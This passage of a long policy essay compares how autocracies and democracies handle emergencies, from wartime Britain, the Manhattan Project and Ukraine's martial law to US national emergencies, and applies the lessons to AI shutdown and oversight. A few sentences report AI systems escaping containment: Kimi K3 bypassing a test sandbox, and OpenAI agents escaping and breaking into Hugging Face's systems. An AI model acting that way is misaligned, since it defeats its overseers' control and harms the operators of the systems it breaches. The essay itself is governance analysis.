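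| May 2026 | Guidelines on AI agents tell developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour |
| July 2026 | President Xi Jinping calls for early warning and emergency response systems for AI |

The Straits Times reports the first three. Xi's remarks appear in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI wants an international halt to the most dangerous AI development and selected the statements to show that China might cooperate, so its collection is not a balanced sample. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that a still newer version of the framework warns that AI may show a "self-accelerating trend".

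Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that a cybersecurity standards committee and the national computer emergency centre issued the second version of the framework with help from leading laboratories, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei. It suggests the document may become a foundation for later policy. The document still falls short of a binding plan for who may switch off which model.

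China already has an emergency system that it could use in an AI crisis. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) proposes using "One Plan, Three Systems", which has assigned responsibilities for disasters since the early 2000s. The paper's proposals focus more on prevention than rescue. Having this system in place is an advantage, because American officials are still debating who should have such powers. But the same system was in place in December 2019. Its procedures applied once officials had declared an emergency, and the delay in Wuhan came before that declaration.

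AI engineers may face the same pressure as Wuhan's doctors. A local government that has promised Beijing a successful AI company will be reluctant to report that the company's model has escaped. The May guidelines require developers to be able to intervene, and Chinese standards let them commission outside safety assessments. According to The Straits Times, China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside the companies, which Anthropic advocates. Engineers who do not trust the official channel have nobody else to tell.

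Beijing may also find it harder to carry out a shutdown than its reputation suggests. China has nearly 1,000 large language models, according to a Bloomberg Intelligence figure that Thorbecke cites, and its leading developers often let anyone download their models. In August one of the best known, Moonshot's Kimi K3, bypassed a restricted test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. If a model like that became dangerous, an order to Moonshot would not affect the copies people had already downloaded. But open models can also help in an emergency. In July, OpenAI agents escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face investigated with a Chinese open model because the more restricted American ones had proved less helpful.

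### False alarms in a surveillance state

AI could still make autocracies faster by helping them notice trouble. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that this is limited by what they call the "autocrat's calibration dilemma". Any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold for flagging someone. A low threshold catches more real opponents but also many innocent people, who may then turn against the government. If the threshold is raised to spare them, the system misses real opponents.

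The numbers are severe because real threats are rare. Suppose a city of 10 million people contains 1,000 organisers of a secret protest.

| Threshold | Organisers caught | Organisers missed | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 900 | 100 | 99,990 |
| High | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

With the low threshold, the system wrongly flags only 1 percent of innocent people, but the police still have about 111 innocent suspects for every organiser. With the high threshold, the police can handle the list, but half the organisers stay free.

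Anastasopoulos and Lian say that more data or better engineering will not remove the dilemma. They are strictly right, since no predictor is perfect, but engineering can make the dilemma much less severe. A system that caught 990 organisers and flagged 100 innocent people would be accurate enough for any secret police. Their stronger argument is that people corrupt the data a better system would need. Citizens who know how the system works wear masks, use coded language and move to private chats, while local officials, whom Beijing judges on stability, manipulate the figures. This provides a mechanism for Enow's claim about China's Covid apps. However, their main example, the end of zero-COVID, is a policy reversal rather than a measured failure of AI, so it is still unknown how often the mechanism operates.

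Democracies, like authoritarian states, must choose a threshold for treating an AI incident as an emergency. In a democracy, though, a wrongly accused person can sue and a newspaper can print the story, so the government hears about its false alarms whether it wants to or not. Missed threats are harder to learn from under either system, because the people who missed them usually control the files.

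### What data would decide the matter?

Better statistics on the same few dozen wars will probably not settle much. The most useful addition would be evidence on wars that leaders considered but decided against, which becomes available when cabinet minutes are released decades later. If democracies choose their wars more carefully, their archives should hold more rejected plans with poor odds than those of autocracies. These records would also show how long each type of government took to decide.

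For pandemics, researchers need the date of the first internal warning in each country, because most studies start with the first official case and miss earlier delays, such as the three weeks lost in Wuhan. They also need monthly deaths from all causes. Autocracies will withhold some of this data, most likely when they have performed badly. Researchers should therefore calculate the result twice, first assuming that the missing countries did as well as the best comparable ones, then assuming that they did as badly as the worst. If the answer changes, the data are not enough to settle the question.

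The case for an authoritarian advantage would be convincing if autocracies noticed dangers as early as democracies with similar income and equally effective civil services, acted sooner, and had lower excess mortality throughout the crisis, including as it ended. At present, only the claim that they act sooner has reasonable support.

No such record exists yet for AI. Outsiders can learn something about Chinese models from foreign tests, like the British one that Kimi K3 evaded, but nothing about how the Chinese government responds. Thorbecke argues that the United States and China should open direct channels for companies and researchers to share safety information. If both sides dated each report and later recorded when they acted on it, the channels would also produce the first comparable figures on how quickly each country notices that an AI system has gone wrong.

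## Did wartime democracies stay accountable?

If open criticism helps democracies fight, they have to preserve it during a war. Britain in the Second World War, the United States from 1941 to 1952 and Ukraine since 2022 all tried to do this while giving their governments sweeping powers. The table applies the five questions to one measure from each country and to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. It is the closest precedent for governing a new technology in secret.

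| Question | British control of people and property, 1940 | Removal of Japanese Americans, 1942 | Manhattan Project, 1942 | Ukrainian martial law, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who declared it? | Parliament, at the cabinet's request | The president | The president, in secret | The president, with parliament's approval |
| On what evidence? | A German advance reported in every newspaper | A general's warnings, which other officials disputed | Scientific reports that very few people saw | An invasion |
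| For how long? | A year at a time | No fixed limit | No fixed limit | Up to 90 days at a time |
| Who could end it? | Parliament | The president, Congress or the courts | In practice, the president | The president and parliament |
| Who found out later? | MPs, through debates and published regulations | Researchers, about 40 years later | Congress and the public, from August 1945 | Reporters and anti-corruption investigators, so far only in part |

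### Britain replaces a prime minister

Germany invaded Norway on 9 April 1940, and by the end of the month British troops were withdrawing. The House of Commons debated the failure on 7 and 8 May. Neville Chamberlain's government won the vote by 281 to 200, a majority of 81, when its normal majority was above 200. More than 40 of its own supporters voted against it, according to The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1940), which called the vote "neither necessary nor opportune".

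That issue of the magazine is dated 10 May, the day Chamberlain resigned. Labour had refused to join a coalition under him, and Germany had attacked France and the Low Countries that morning. In one of the most dangerous weeks of the war, Parliament had questioned the government about a military failure and brought down its leader within three days. But Winston Churchill, who shared responsibility for the failure because he had run the naval side of the Norwegian campaign, became prime minister.

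### Sweeping powers in an afternoon

Twelve days later the new government asked for what Clement Attlee, Churchill's Labour colleague, called "complete control over persons and property". Attlee began speaking at 3.25 p.m. on 22 May, according to Hansard (1940), the official record of parliamentary debates, and MPs could collect copies of the Bill only then. The House of Lords adjourned to wait for the Bill. The King gave his assent at 6.09 p.m., according to the Socialist Party of Great Britain's *Everything and Everybody*, so the process took two hours and 44 minutes. The Minister of Labour could now order anyone to do any job. Time magazine reported that The Times of London had described Britons as placing their "ancient liberties" in "pawn for victory".

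Preparation made this speed possible. Officials had kept draft emergency regulations up to date between the wars, and Parliament had passed the original Act in August 1939. The new Bill extended a system that MPs already knew.

The Act also left Parliament some control. It extended the powers for only one more year. Ministers had to put each regulation before the Commons as soon as they made it, and MPs could annul it. James Maxton, who had forced a vote against the 1939 powers, said he was just as hostile to these, but he let the Bill through. He promised to examine the regulations in case ministers were exploiting a time when "people tend to get nervy". Sir Herbert Williams supported the Bill but gave an example of what could go wrong. Four days earlier an official had requisitioned 160 buses for the army, which had used them so badly that 100 were already under repair (Hansard).

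Nobody amended the Bill, and MPs could hardly have examined it properly in under three hours. But they knew why the government wanted it, because German tanks had reached the Channel two days before. In a technological crisis, the evidence might be secret, and a legislature that passed a law this quickly would then be relying on the government's word.

### Detention without trial

Regulation 18B let the Home Secretary detain people without trial. When Labour and Liberal MPs tried to annul it in October 1939, the government offered to change the wording. The Home Secretary had only needed to be satisfied that someone was a danger, but the revised version required him to have "reasonable cause to believe" it. The regulation also required him to tell Parliament every month how many people he was holding and how often he had rejected the advice of the committee that heard detainees' objections.

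The cabinet decided on mass detentions of the far right on 22 May 1940, the same day as the new Act. Police arrested Sir Oswald Mosley, the leader of the British fascists, the next morning, and by December more than a thousand people were in custody under 18B. Detainees could appear before the committee but could not see the statement about them that it had received from MI5, the security service.

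The courts gave them little help. Robert Liversidge, a businessman held in Brixton prison, sued the Home Secretary for false imprisonment. In *Liversidge v Anderson* (1941), four of the five judges in the House of Lords held that a court could ask whether the minister really believed he had reasonable cause, but not whether he actually had it. This undid most of what MPs had gained by changing the wording. Lord Atkin dissented, saying that "amid the clash of arms, the laws are not silent". According to ICLR's *Case Law On Trial* (2015), his opinion is the one everyone now recalls. The House of Lords accepted in 1980 that he had been right. Lord Sumption, a former Supreme Court judge, cited the case to a parliamentary committee during the Covid pandemic, according to McKinney's *Corona-vires*.

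Simpson (1988), in *Detention without Trial in the Second World War*, blames the secrecy of the security authorities and argues that habits of respect for liberty protect people better than formal procedures do. A comparison with the United States supports his argument about habits. According to Simpson, British and American courts each freed one detainee during the war, in Britain a Captain Budd. *Courts and the Executive in Wartime*, an article in the California Law Review, finds that judges in both countries deferred extensively to the government. Yet Britain held about a thousand people under Regulation 18B, while the United States detained some 80,000 of its own citizens.

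The difference came mainly from political leaders. Churchill had approved the detentions of 1940, but by 1943 he was calling imprisonment without charge "in the highest degree odious". Fewer than 500 people were still in custody that summer. Public opinion was less forgiving, and crowds protested when the government released Mosley in November 1943 because he was ill. Even the National Council for Civil Liberties wanted him kept in prison.

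Britain treated foreigners much worse. In the summer of 1940 it interned about 27,000 people from enemy countries, using the Crown's ancient powers rather than 18B. Pistol notes in *Internment during the Second World War* that most were refugees from religious or political persecution. On 2 July a German submarine sank the *Arandora Star*, a ship taking internees to Canada, and about 800 people died. MPs attacked the policy in the Commons eight days later, and by the end of the month the government had published categories of people it would release. Most of the refugees were free within about a year. They had no vote in Britain, so they depended on a few MPs and newspapers to take up their case.

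### The confidence vote of July 1942

On 21 June 1942 the British garrison at Tobruk, in Libya, surrendered to a smaller force. Some MPs responded with a motion of no confidence in "the central direction of the war", and the Commons debated it on 1 and 2 July while British troops were fighting in Egypt. Aneurin Bevan, a Labour MP, told the House that "the Prime Minister wins Debate after Debate and loses battle after battle" (Hansard (1942)). He answered the complaint that this was the wrong time by saying there would never be a right time, because battles would continue throughout the war.

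Churchill won by 475 votes to 25, but he first had to explain himself at length. He admitted that the first new British tanks had "grievous defects". He also had to say why the army lacked dive bombers and why he had not sent a different general. The debate therefore held the government to account, though it was never likely to fall.

Wartime debate in Parliament was unequal. The Spectator (1942) pointed out that critics could use failures the enemy already knew about, while ministers often could not reply without revealing their plans. The Commons partly solved this by holding some debates in secret session, which Churchill said had "high virtue".

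Britain held no general election between 1935 and 1945, as Verfassungsblog's *Democracy Under Total War* (2022) notes, but voters could still express discontent when a seat fell vacant. The main parties had agreed not to fight each other for vacant seats, but independents won four of them between March and June 1942. Two of these independents then voted against Churchill in July. Voters removed his government in the 1945 general election, held before Japan surrendered.

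A committee in Washington was already showing that a middle course between supporting a government and replacing it could work in wartime when Churchill told the House that none did. He said the House's duty was "to sustain the Government or to change the Government".

### The Truman Committee

In early 1941, before the United States entered the war, a little-known Missouri senator named Harry Truman visited army camps and found contractors wasting public money. On 1 March the Senate created a committee to investigate defence spending, made Truman its chairman and gave it $15,000.

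The Truman Committee relied heavily on tips from workers and businesses. Its staff checked them, and the senators then questioned the officials or companies involved, in private if the subject was secret. The committee usually showed a draft report to the people it criticised, so that they could correct errors in it or fix the problem before publication. While Truman was chairman, all the members, Democrats and Republicans, signed every report. He had studied a congressional committee that interfered with generals during the Civil War, and he kept his own away from strategy.

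The Truman Committee's inquiries affected the equipment soldiers received. In 1943 it found that a Curtiss-Wright factory in Ohio had been selling the Army defective aircraft engines after inspectors approved them. The Army first denied this, then investigated and convicted three of its officers of neglect of duty.

By the time it closed in 1948, the committee had held more than 400 public hearings, published 51 reports and spent less than $1 million. Estimates of its savings usually run from $10 billion to $15 billion, or roughly 3 to 5 percent of what the United States spent on the war. Nobody can verify those figures, because they depend on how much more officials would have wasted without the committee. A better-grounded estimate came from the general in charge of army construction, who credited the committee with saving $250 million on camps, more than 250 times what its work cost.

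I can find no good evidence that the committee slowed the war effort. It examined contracts while companies were carrying them out, and the companies did not have to wait for its approval. An AI oversight committee could work the same way, with staff inside the relevant agencies from the first day and no power to delay an urgent order.

### The removal of Japanese Americans

On 19 February 1942 President Franklin Roosevelt signed an order that let army commanders exclude anyone from military areas. General John DeWitt, who commanded the West Coast, used it to remove about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, two-thirds of them American citizens. Most ended up in guarded camps inland. Congress made it a crime to disobey the army's orders, and no member of either house voted against the bill. Truman's committee did not look into the camps.

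Fred Korematsu, a welder from Oakland, defied an army order to leave his home and appealed against his conviction. On 18 December 1944 the Supreme Court upheld it by six votes to three in *Korematsu v. United States*, accepting the army's judgement that the danger was urgent. Justice Robert Jackson warned in dissent that the principle would lie about "like a loaded weapon" for any later official to use.

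The same day, in a case brought by Mitsuye Endo, the Court ruled unanimously that the government could not detain a citizen it admitted was loyal. The ruling came 34 months after Roosevelt's order and a day after the government announced that most people could return to the coast, so the policy was already ending.

Elections did not protect the detainees either. The War Department told the cabinet in May 1944 that it no longer had a military reason to exclude loyal citizens. Roosevelt waited until after the November election to act, which kept tens of thousands of people in camps for about six more months. Many of those detained could not vote against him because the law barred first-generation immigrants from Japan from becoming citizens.

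The evidence came out in the early 1980s, when the researcher Aiko Herzig-Yoshinaga found a surviving copy of DeWitt's original report. DeWitt had written that the army could not tell loyal people from disloyal ones, no matter how much time it had. The War Department wanted to argue in court that there had been no time to hold individual hearings, so it changed the text and destroyed the other copies. Other files showed that government lawyers had known that the FBI and the radio regulator rejected DeWitt's claims about signals to Japanese ships, but had not plainly told the Court.

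A federal judge threw out Korematsu's conviction in 1983, and Congress voted to compensate surviving internees five years later. Officials had invented the claim that they had no time. The wartime judges could have discovered this only if they had been willing to ask for the documents.

### The steel mills

The courts acted much faster in 1952. Truman was by then president, and the country was fighting in Korea. On 8 April, hours before steelworkers were due to strike, he ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills. The companies went to court that night. A district judge ruled against the government on 29 April, and the Supreme Court upheld that ruling by six votes to three on 2 June. It held in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that Truman had no authority to seize the mills. He returned them immediately.

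*Youngstown* took 55 days, compared with about 29 months for Endo's petition, filed in July 1942. It involved no secret evidence and raised a fairly simple question of law. The steel companies also had excellent lawyers and a sympathetic press, while Endo was in a camp. The Korean War was smaller than the Second World War, and Truman was unpopular. So *Youngstown* suggests that courts can restrain a wartime president, but mostly on behalf of people who already have some power. An AI company that receives a shutdown order would be in a similar position to the steel companies, but a hospital or small business that relied on its model might not be.

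After the ruling, the workers struck for 53 days, and the defence secretary complained of severe damage to military production. In 1947 Congress had passed a law that let the president seek a court order postponing a strike like this for 80 days. Truman disliked the law and chose not to use it, so part of the damage came from his own decision.

### Building the bomb in secret

Roosevelt approved the full atomic programme in 1942. The Army hid its cost in the general military budget, under headings such as "expediting production". By the end of the war the project had spent about $2 billion. At its peak it employed more than 100,000 people, most of whom did not know what they were making.

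| Date | What Congress or Truman learned |
|---|---|
| June 1943 | Truman's committee asks about a huge plant at Hanford, in Washington state; the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, asks him to stop, and he agrees |
| February 1944 | Stimson tells three leaders of the House of Representatives |
| March 1944 | Truman asks again after reports of waste; Stimson refuses |
| June 1944 | Stimson tells four senators |
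| May 1945 | Five members of the House committee that approves spending visit the plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee |
| 25 April 1945 | Truman, president since 12 April, receives his first full briefing |
| 6 August 1945 | The public learns of the bomb when the United States drops one on Hiroshima |

In 1944 Stimson told seven congressional leaders about the atomic bomb project, and they agreed to secure its funding without explaining it to their colleagues. Congress had 531 members, so roughly one in 76 knew. Even those seven could not consult their staff or an independent scientist. Truman, the senator best qualified to look for waste, learned very little about the project. Roosevelt did not tell him about the bomb even during Truman's 82 days as vice-president, so Truman had less than four months as president to learn about it before he used it.

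Congress probably would not have stopped the project if more members had known. None of the seven who knew about it objected, and most Americans approved of the bombing afterwards. Supporters of secrecy can add that Germany and Japan never found out how far the project had got.

But secrecy excluded people who might have asked whether the original reason still applied. The United States had begun the project largely because it feared that Germany would build a bomb first. In November 1944 an American intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that the Germans were not close to building one. The work continued at full speed, now with Japan as the likely target. There may have been good reasons for that, but no court or congressional committee reviewed them. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left the project. In July 1945 about 70 scientists in Chicago signed a petition asking Truman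 not to use the bomb unless Japan had first refused published surrender terms. The petition went through the Army and never reached him.

Soviet intelligence had at least two physicists inside the Los Alamos laboratory, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, so Stalin's government knew far more about the bomb's design than Congress did. Withholding information from legislators did not protect the secret from a capable spy service. This matters for AI companies that may already be targets of such services.

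People who lived near the sites waited longest for an explanation. Hanford released large amounts of radioactive iodine in the mid-1940s, and the public learned the details only in 1986, when the government published thousands of pages of records. New Mexico residents who had lived downwind of the first bomb test, in July 1945, became eligible for federal compensation in July 2025.

### What Congress took back in 1946

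After Hiroshima, the War Department backed a bill that would have left atomic energy under strong military influence. Many of the project's scientists campaigned against it, and Congress instead passed the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946. The Act gave control to five civilian commissioners, whom the Senate had to confirm. It also created a joint committee of 18 members of Congress and required the commissioners to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". Members chosen by Congress could now ask about the programme at any time, whereas Stimson had previously decided for himself whom to tell.

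The same Act made nearly all information about atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even outside the government. So the Act restored accountability to a small committee but much less to the public. Senator Brien McMahon, the Act's main sponsor, complained in 1949 that Congress did not know how many atomic bombs the country had. He compared it to a general who had to train troops without knowing how many rounds of ammunition they would receive.

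The reported proposals on AI and cryptography would require researchers to have clearances and let the NSA see findings first. They resemble the secrecy rules of 1946, but so far they include nothing like the joint committee. An exact copy of that committee would not be enough, because the government owned the atomic project, while private companies own the AI models and know most about them. The new committee would need the right to question those companies directly and its own engineers to judge the answers.

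### Ukraine since 2022

Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky declared martial law on 24 February 2022, the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion, and parliament approved it the same day. Parliament has renewed it about every 90 days since. On 26 October 2026, 293 members voted to extend it until 29 January 2027, according to the Центр журналистских расследований's *Рада продлила военное положение и мобилизацию еще на 90 дней* (2026). One member voted against this extension, the 21st, according to h.ua's *Рада продовжила воєнний стан і загальну мобілізацію до 29 січня 2027 року* (2026).

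Under Ackerman's rule, each renewal would by now need an 80 percent majority. A vote of 293 to one easily meets that threshold if only the votes cast are counted. If all 450 seats are counted, it falls 67 votes short. Several dozen of those seats are empty, however, some because they represent territory Russia occupies. Few people would think Ukraine's emergency had ended because too many members were absent, so a country that adopts such a rule should decide beforehand how to count vacant seats.

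Ukrainian law forbids national elections under martial law. Voters last elected a parliament in July 2019, and President Zelensky's five-year term would normally have ended in May 2024. The reasons for waiting are strong, because millions of citizens are abroad, in the army or under occupation, and Russia could bomb polling stations. Polls have repeatedly found that most Ukrainians do not want an election before the fighting stops. In February 2025, parliament declared that Zelensky remained the legitimate president, a day after its first vote on the declaration fell short of a majority.

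Samuel Issacharoff, the law professor who wrote the Verfassungsblog article, argued early in the war that a legislature's most important job in an emergency is to stop the executive from changing the structure of government on its own. On 22 July 2025, Ukraine's parliament did the opposite, passing a law with 263 votes that gave the prosecutor general, whom the president nominates, power over the country's two main anti-corruption agencies. Both had been investigating people close to Zelensky. He signed the law the same day and said the agencies needed clearing of Russian influence.

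Thousands protested in Kyiv that night and in other cities over the following days, although martial law allows the authorities to ban such gatherings. These were the largest protests against the government since the invasion. European officials warned that the law endangered Ukraine's path to EU membership and some of its funding. On 31 July parliament restored the agencies' independence by 331 votes to none, with support from many members who had backed the first law nine days earlier.

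The reversal soon mattered. In November 2025 the agencies announced an investigation into about $100 million in kickbacks in the energy sector. Parliament dismissed two ministers, and Zelensky's chief of staff resigned after investigators searched his home. If the July law had survived, the prosecutor general could have taken over the case or moved it elsewhere.

Reporters have also held Ukrainian officials to account during the war. In January 2023 the journalist Yurii Nikolov revealed that the defence ministry had agreed to pay more than twice the shop price for eggs to feed soldiers. A deputy minister resigned within days, and parliament soon required the ministry to publish prices for some purchases.

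Ukraine's case shows that public pressure can work quickly even in a war for survival, but the protests succeeded partly because of outside help. Ukraine needs European money, so European governments could add their own pressure. No foreign lender has that kind of influence over the United States. The protesters also needed to know what the law said, so they could not have marched against a secret order.

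Ukrainian soldiers have had less success. Parliament removed a clause from the 2024 mobilisation law that would have let them leave after 36 months of service, so many who joined in 2022 still have no fixed date for going home. Parliament votes every 90 days to extend mobilisation, separately from its vote on martial law, but no court or committee decides whether an individual has served long enough.

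### Who paid when the checks were slow

| Decision | What corrected it | Time from decision to correction | Who bore the cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's law on anti-corruption agencies, 2025 | Protests and European pressure | 9 days | Almost nobody |
| Seizure of American steel mills, 1952 | The Supreme Court | 55 days | Steel companies |
| Mass internment of refugees in Britain, 1940 | MPs and the press | Weeks for the first change of policy, about a year for most releases | Refugees |
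| Removal of Japanese Americans, 1942 | The government, followed a day later by the Supreme Court | 34 months to the end of exclusion, 46 years to compensation | Mostly citizens, and according to Pistol mostly children |
| Secrecy about Hanford's radioactive releases, 1940s | Publication of government records | About 40 years | People living nearby |

Wartime democracies corrected decisions quickly when the decision was public and someone with influence opposed it, and slowly when it was secret or affected people without votes or powerful friends. An AI shutdown might have features of both, since the company could object at once while its customers and the public saw none of the evidence. So if a legislature can add only one check on a secret power, it should probably choose a standing committee with its own investigators, which doesn't have to wait for a victim who knows enough to complain.

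These cases are a weak basis for any general rule. All three countries already had working parliaments and free newspapers when the crisis began, and none lost its war while those institutions were still working. The cases are also unusually well documented, and a government that successfully hid its mistakes would not appear in the table. The cases cannot show that accountability helped win a war, because nobody knows how Britain would have fought under Chamberlain or how much Congress would have delayed the bomb.

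The wartime examples are least useful for a danger that gives a government only minutes or hours to act. Even Britain's Act of May 1940 depended on a Parliament that was already sitting. During the debate, an MP, Oswald Lewis, asked whether the government would have every power it needed if Parliament could not meet. A country preparing for an AI emergency would have to answer his question in advance and decide who would question the government until Parliament could meet again.

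## Are emergency powers given back?

Britain dropped detention without trial within days of Germany's surrender in May 1945, but the police could demand wartime identity cards until 1952. A government can return one emergency power and keep another, or end an emergency and write the same powers into ordinary law. The formal end of an emergency is therefore weak evidence that the powers have gone. Some researchers instead measure what happens to a country's democracy during and after an emergency.

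### Sixty democracies

Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*, studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 75 percent more likely under a state of emergency to undergo autocratization, a measurable decline in democratic institutions. Their earlier version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the figure at 59 percent.

Both figures are relative. If a democracy had a 4 percent chance of declining in an ordinary year, a 75 percent increase would make it 7 percent, so most emergencies would still pass without a decline.

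The data on democracy come from V-Dem, a Swedish research institute that surveys more than 3,000 country experts. In Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), Lührmann and Rooney report that the experts' ratings showed 54 cases of substantial decline or breakdown. They matched the ratings with two existing records of declared emergencies and adjusted for other influences, such as economic development and inequality. Where a substantial decline coincided with an emergency, 86 percent of the democracies eventually collapsed. That figure describes countries already in serious trouble, so it is weak evidence of how dangerous a typical emergency is.

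A crisis can both lead a government to declare an emergency and cause decline, so the 75 percent figure does not show that emergencies cause decline. Suppose emergencies do no harm, but crises such as coup attempts and insurgencies triple the yearly risk of decline, from 2 to 6 percent. Suppose also that governments declare emergencies in half of crisis years and in one calm year out of twenty. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 yearly records from many countries, 100 of them from crisis years.

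| | Years | Expected declines | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an emergency | 95 | 3.9 | 4.1% |
| Without an emergency | 905 | 20.1 | 2.2% |

In this example, decline is 85 percent more likely under an emergency even though emergencies have no effect on it. Researchers can correct for this only if they know how severe each crisis was, and they cannot learn that from figures on income and inequality. A leader's intentions are another problem, because a president who already plans to weaken the courts may declare an emergency for convenience and might have found another way without it. The earlier title of Lührmann and Rooney's paper compares an emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse.

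### Disasters as a test

Natural disasters offer a better test because leaders cannot cause them. In *The abuse of emergency provisions*, Peltz studied consolidated democracies from 1973 to 2018. Emergencies declared after natural disasters were not associated with democratic decline, while those declared over man-made events at home were. This suggests that the political crisis, or the leader's use of it, does more damage than the declaration itself.

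Beacham and Hafner-Burton (2024), in *Climate Disasters Are Putting Democracies to the Test*, are more pessimistic. They studied nearly 100 democracies since the 1970s and found that repeated natural disasters made democratic backsliding 1.5 times more likely, particularly in countries with weak governments. They mainly blame emergency measures, which are hard to reverse. But they measured the effect of the disasters themselves, which can also hurt democracy in other ways. For example, a slow rescue can lead to protests, and the protests to a crackdown.

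Between 1990 and 2011, natural disasters killed more people in countries whose constitutions gave the executive more emergency powers, even after adjusting for income and the number of people affected. This weakens the argument that emergency powers are worth the risk because they save lives. The power to suspend rights accounted for most of the difference in deaths. However, the pattern was the same whether or not the government had declared an emergency. Powers that a government had not activated can hardly have caused deaths, so a permissive constitution may partly reflect a government that faces few checks in general.

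The evidence on terrorism is similarly hard to interpret. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2020), in *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?*, found that governments in 79 countries generally became substantially more repressive after declaring an emergency. Countries already under a state of emergency were also more likely to suffer further attacks. That could mean emergencies don't prevent terrorism, or that governments keep them in force where they expect more attacks.

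### Fifty years of the National Emergencies Act

In the early 1970s the US Senate set up a committee to study the effects of ending the one national emergency it thought was in force, which President Truman had declared in 1950 over "communist imperialism". The committee found four in force, the oldest from the banking crisis of 1933. According to the Congressional Research Service's report *National Emergencies Act* (2025), this discovery led to the 1976 Act that still governs most American emergencies.

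The National Emergencies Act does not define an emergency. The president declares one by issuing a proclamation, sending it to Congress and publishing it. Goitein counts 137 statutory provisions that a declaration can activate. Some let the president take over communications facilities, freeze Americans' assets without a judge's approval or control domestic transport.

An emergency ends if the president cancels it, fails to renew it within the year, or signs a resolution from Congress ending it. The National Emergencies Act originally let Congress end an emergency without the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court held in an immigration case that Congress cannot use such a "legislative veto", and in 1985 Congress amended the Act to require a resolution that the president can veto.

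The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* suggests that at least 45 US national emergencies were in force in June 2026. *Manufactured Emergencies* (2020), a Yale Law Journal essay, puts the number at 31 in February 2019. The Cato Institute's count is slightly higher than 45, probably in part because presidents neither cancelled nor renewed a few declarations, such as one from 2009 on swine flu. Six of the 45 date from the twentieth century. The oldest, from November 1979, froze Iranian government property during the hostage crisis.

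Most of these 45 emergencies support sanctions on foreign governments or individuals, and Goitein notes that Congress has largely accepted this as a routine tool of foreign policy. But a president can later use such an emergency for a less routine purpose. The Venezuela emergency, declared in 2015 to impose sanctions, became the basis in March 2025 for tariffs on countries that buy Venezuelan oil.

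Presidents have revoked or dropped more than thirty emergencies, although they replaced several of these with new ones. Members of Congress had introduced 16 resolutions to end an emergency by February 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service, but only one had become law. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 118–3* (2023) ended the Covid emergency on 10 April 2023, when President Biden had already announced that he would end it on 11 May. In 2019 both houses voted twice to end President Trump's emergency over the border wall, but he vetoed both resolutions.

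The Act also requires each house to meet every six months to consider a vote on every emergency, which would now mean doing so about 90 times a year. Representative Romano Mazzoli, who supported the Act, said Congress was "consciously and deliberately forcing ourselves to come to grips" with emergencies. A Senate committee held two reviews in 1980, but the Congressional Research Service found no public record of another discussion of ending an emergency until the Congress of 2005–2006.

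Even the president's yearly deadline for renewing an emergency has had little effect. An Iran emergency declared in 1995 is still in force, although the Brennan Center notes that it technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the White House renewed it late.

Goitein thinks presidents' self-restraint protected the system until 2019. Before then, presidents had rarely declared emergencies for anything except sanctions, and the few other declarations all followed sudden events, such as Hurricane Katrina. Trump's border wall emergency was the first declared expressly to get around Congress in a policy dispute. Biden tried something similar when he used an emergency power to forgive student debt, but the Supreme Court stopped him. Trump declared nine more emergencies in the first eight months of his second term, while Biden declared 11 in four years.

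### Surveillance under the PATRIOT Act

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act within seven weeks of the September 11 attacks. Because it had acted so quickly, it gave 16 of the new surveillance provisions a sunset clause.

| Date | What happened to the 16 provisions |
|---|---|
| October 2001 | Congress sets them to expire at the end of 2005 |
| March 2006 | After two short extensions, Congress makes 14 permanent and renews the other two until the end of 2009 |
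| December 2009 to May 2011 | Congress extends the two provisions four times, finally until June 2015 |
| June 2015 | They lapse for a day; Congress then narrows one and renews both until December 2019 |
| March 2020 | After another short extension, both lapse |

Fourteen of the USA Patriot Act's 16 temporary powers became permanent in less than five years. The other two were roving wiretaps, which follow a suspect from one phone to another, and section 215, which let investigators obtain business records relevant to a terrorism inquiry. These lasted more than 18 years before expiring in March 2020, and the government could still use them afterward for investigations that had already begun.

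Section 215 shows that a sunset clause can fail when legislators must vote on a power without being told how it is used. From 2006 the National Security Agency secretly used Section 215 to collect records of nearly all Americans' phone calls, including the numbers and times but not the conversations. Before the 2011 renewal vote, the House intelligence committee did not pass the government's classified description of the programme to other members, so many of them renewed the power without knowing its main use.

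The public learned of the programme in June 2013 from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor. In January 2014 a government privacy board reported that it could find no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In May 2015 an appeals court ruled that section 215 had never authorised it. The power was due to expire three weeks later, so its supporters needed a new law and accepted one that ended the mass collection.

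Without the sunset clause, supporters of the programme could have blocked reform. The clause therefore worked nine years after the collection began under section 215, once the public had the evidence. Another part of the 2001 Act shows what can happen without a deadline. In it, Congress permanently allowed police to search a home and tell the owner later. By 2013, fewer than 1 percent of requests to use that power concerned terrorism.

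### The emergency tariffs of 2025

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets a president restrict foreign transactions after declaring a national emergency. No president had used it to impose tariffs before 2025, and Goitein pointed out that its long list of permitted actions does not mention them. The Trump administration based its tariffs on a phrase that allows the president to "regulate" imports.

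| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 February 2025 | Trump declares emergencies over drugs and the border, and orders tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China |
| 4 February | The first of these tariffs, on Chinese goods, takes effect |
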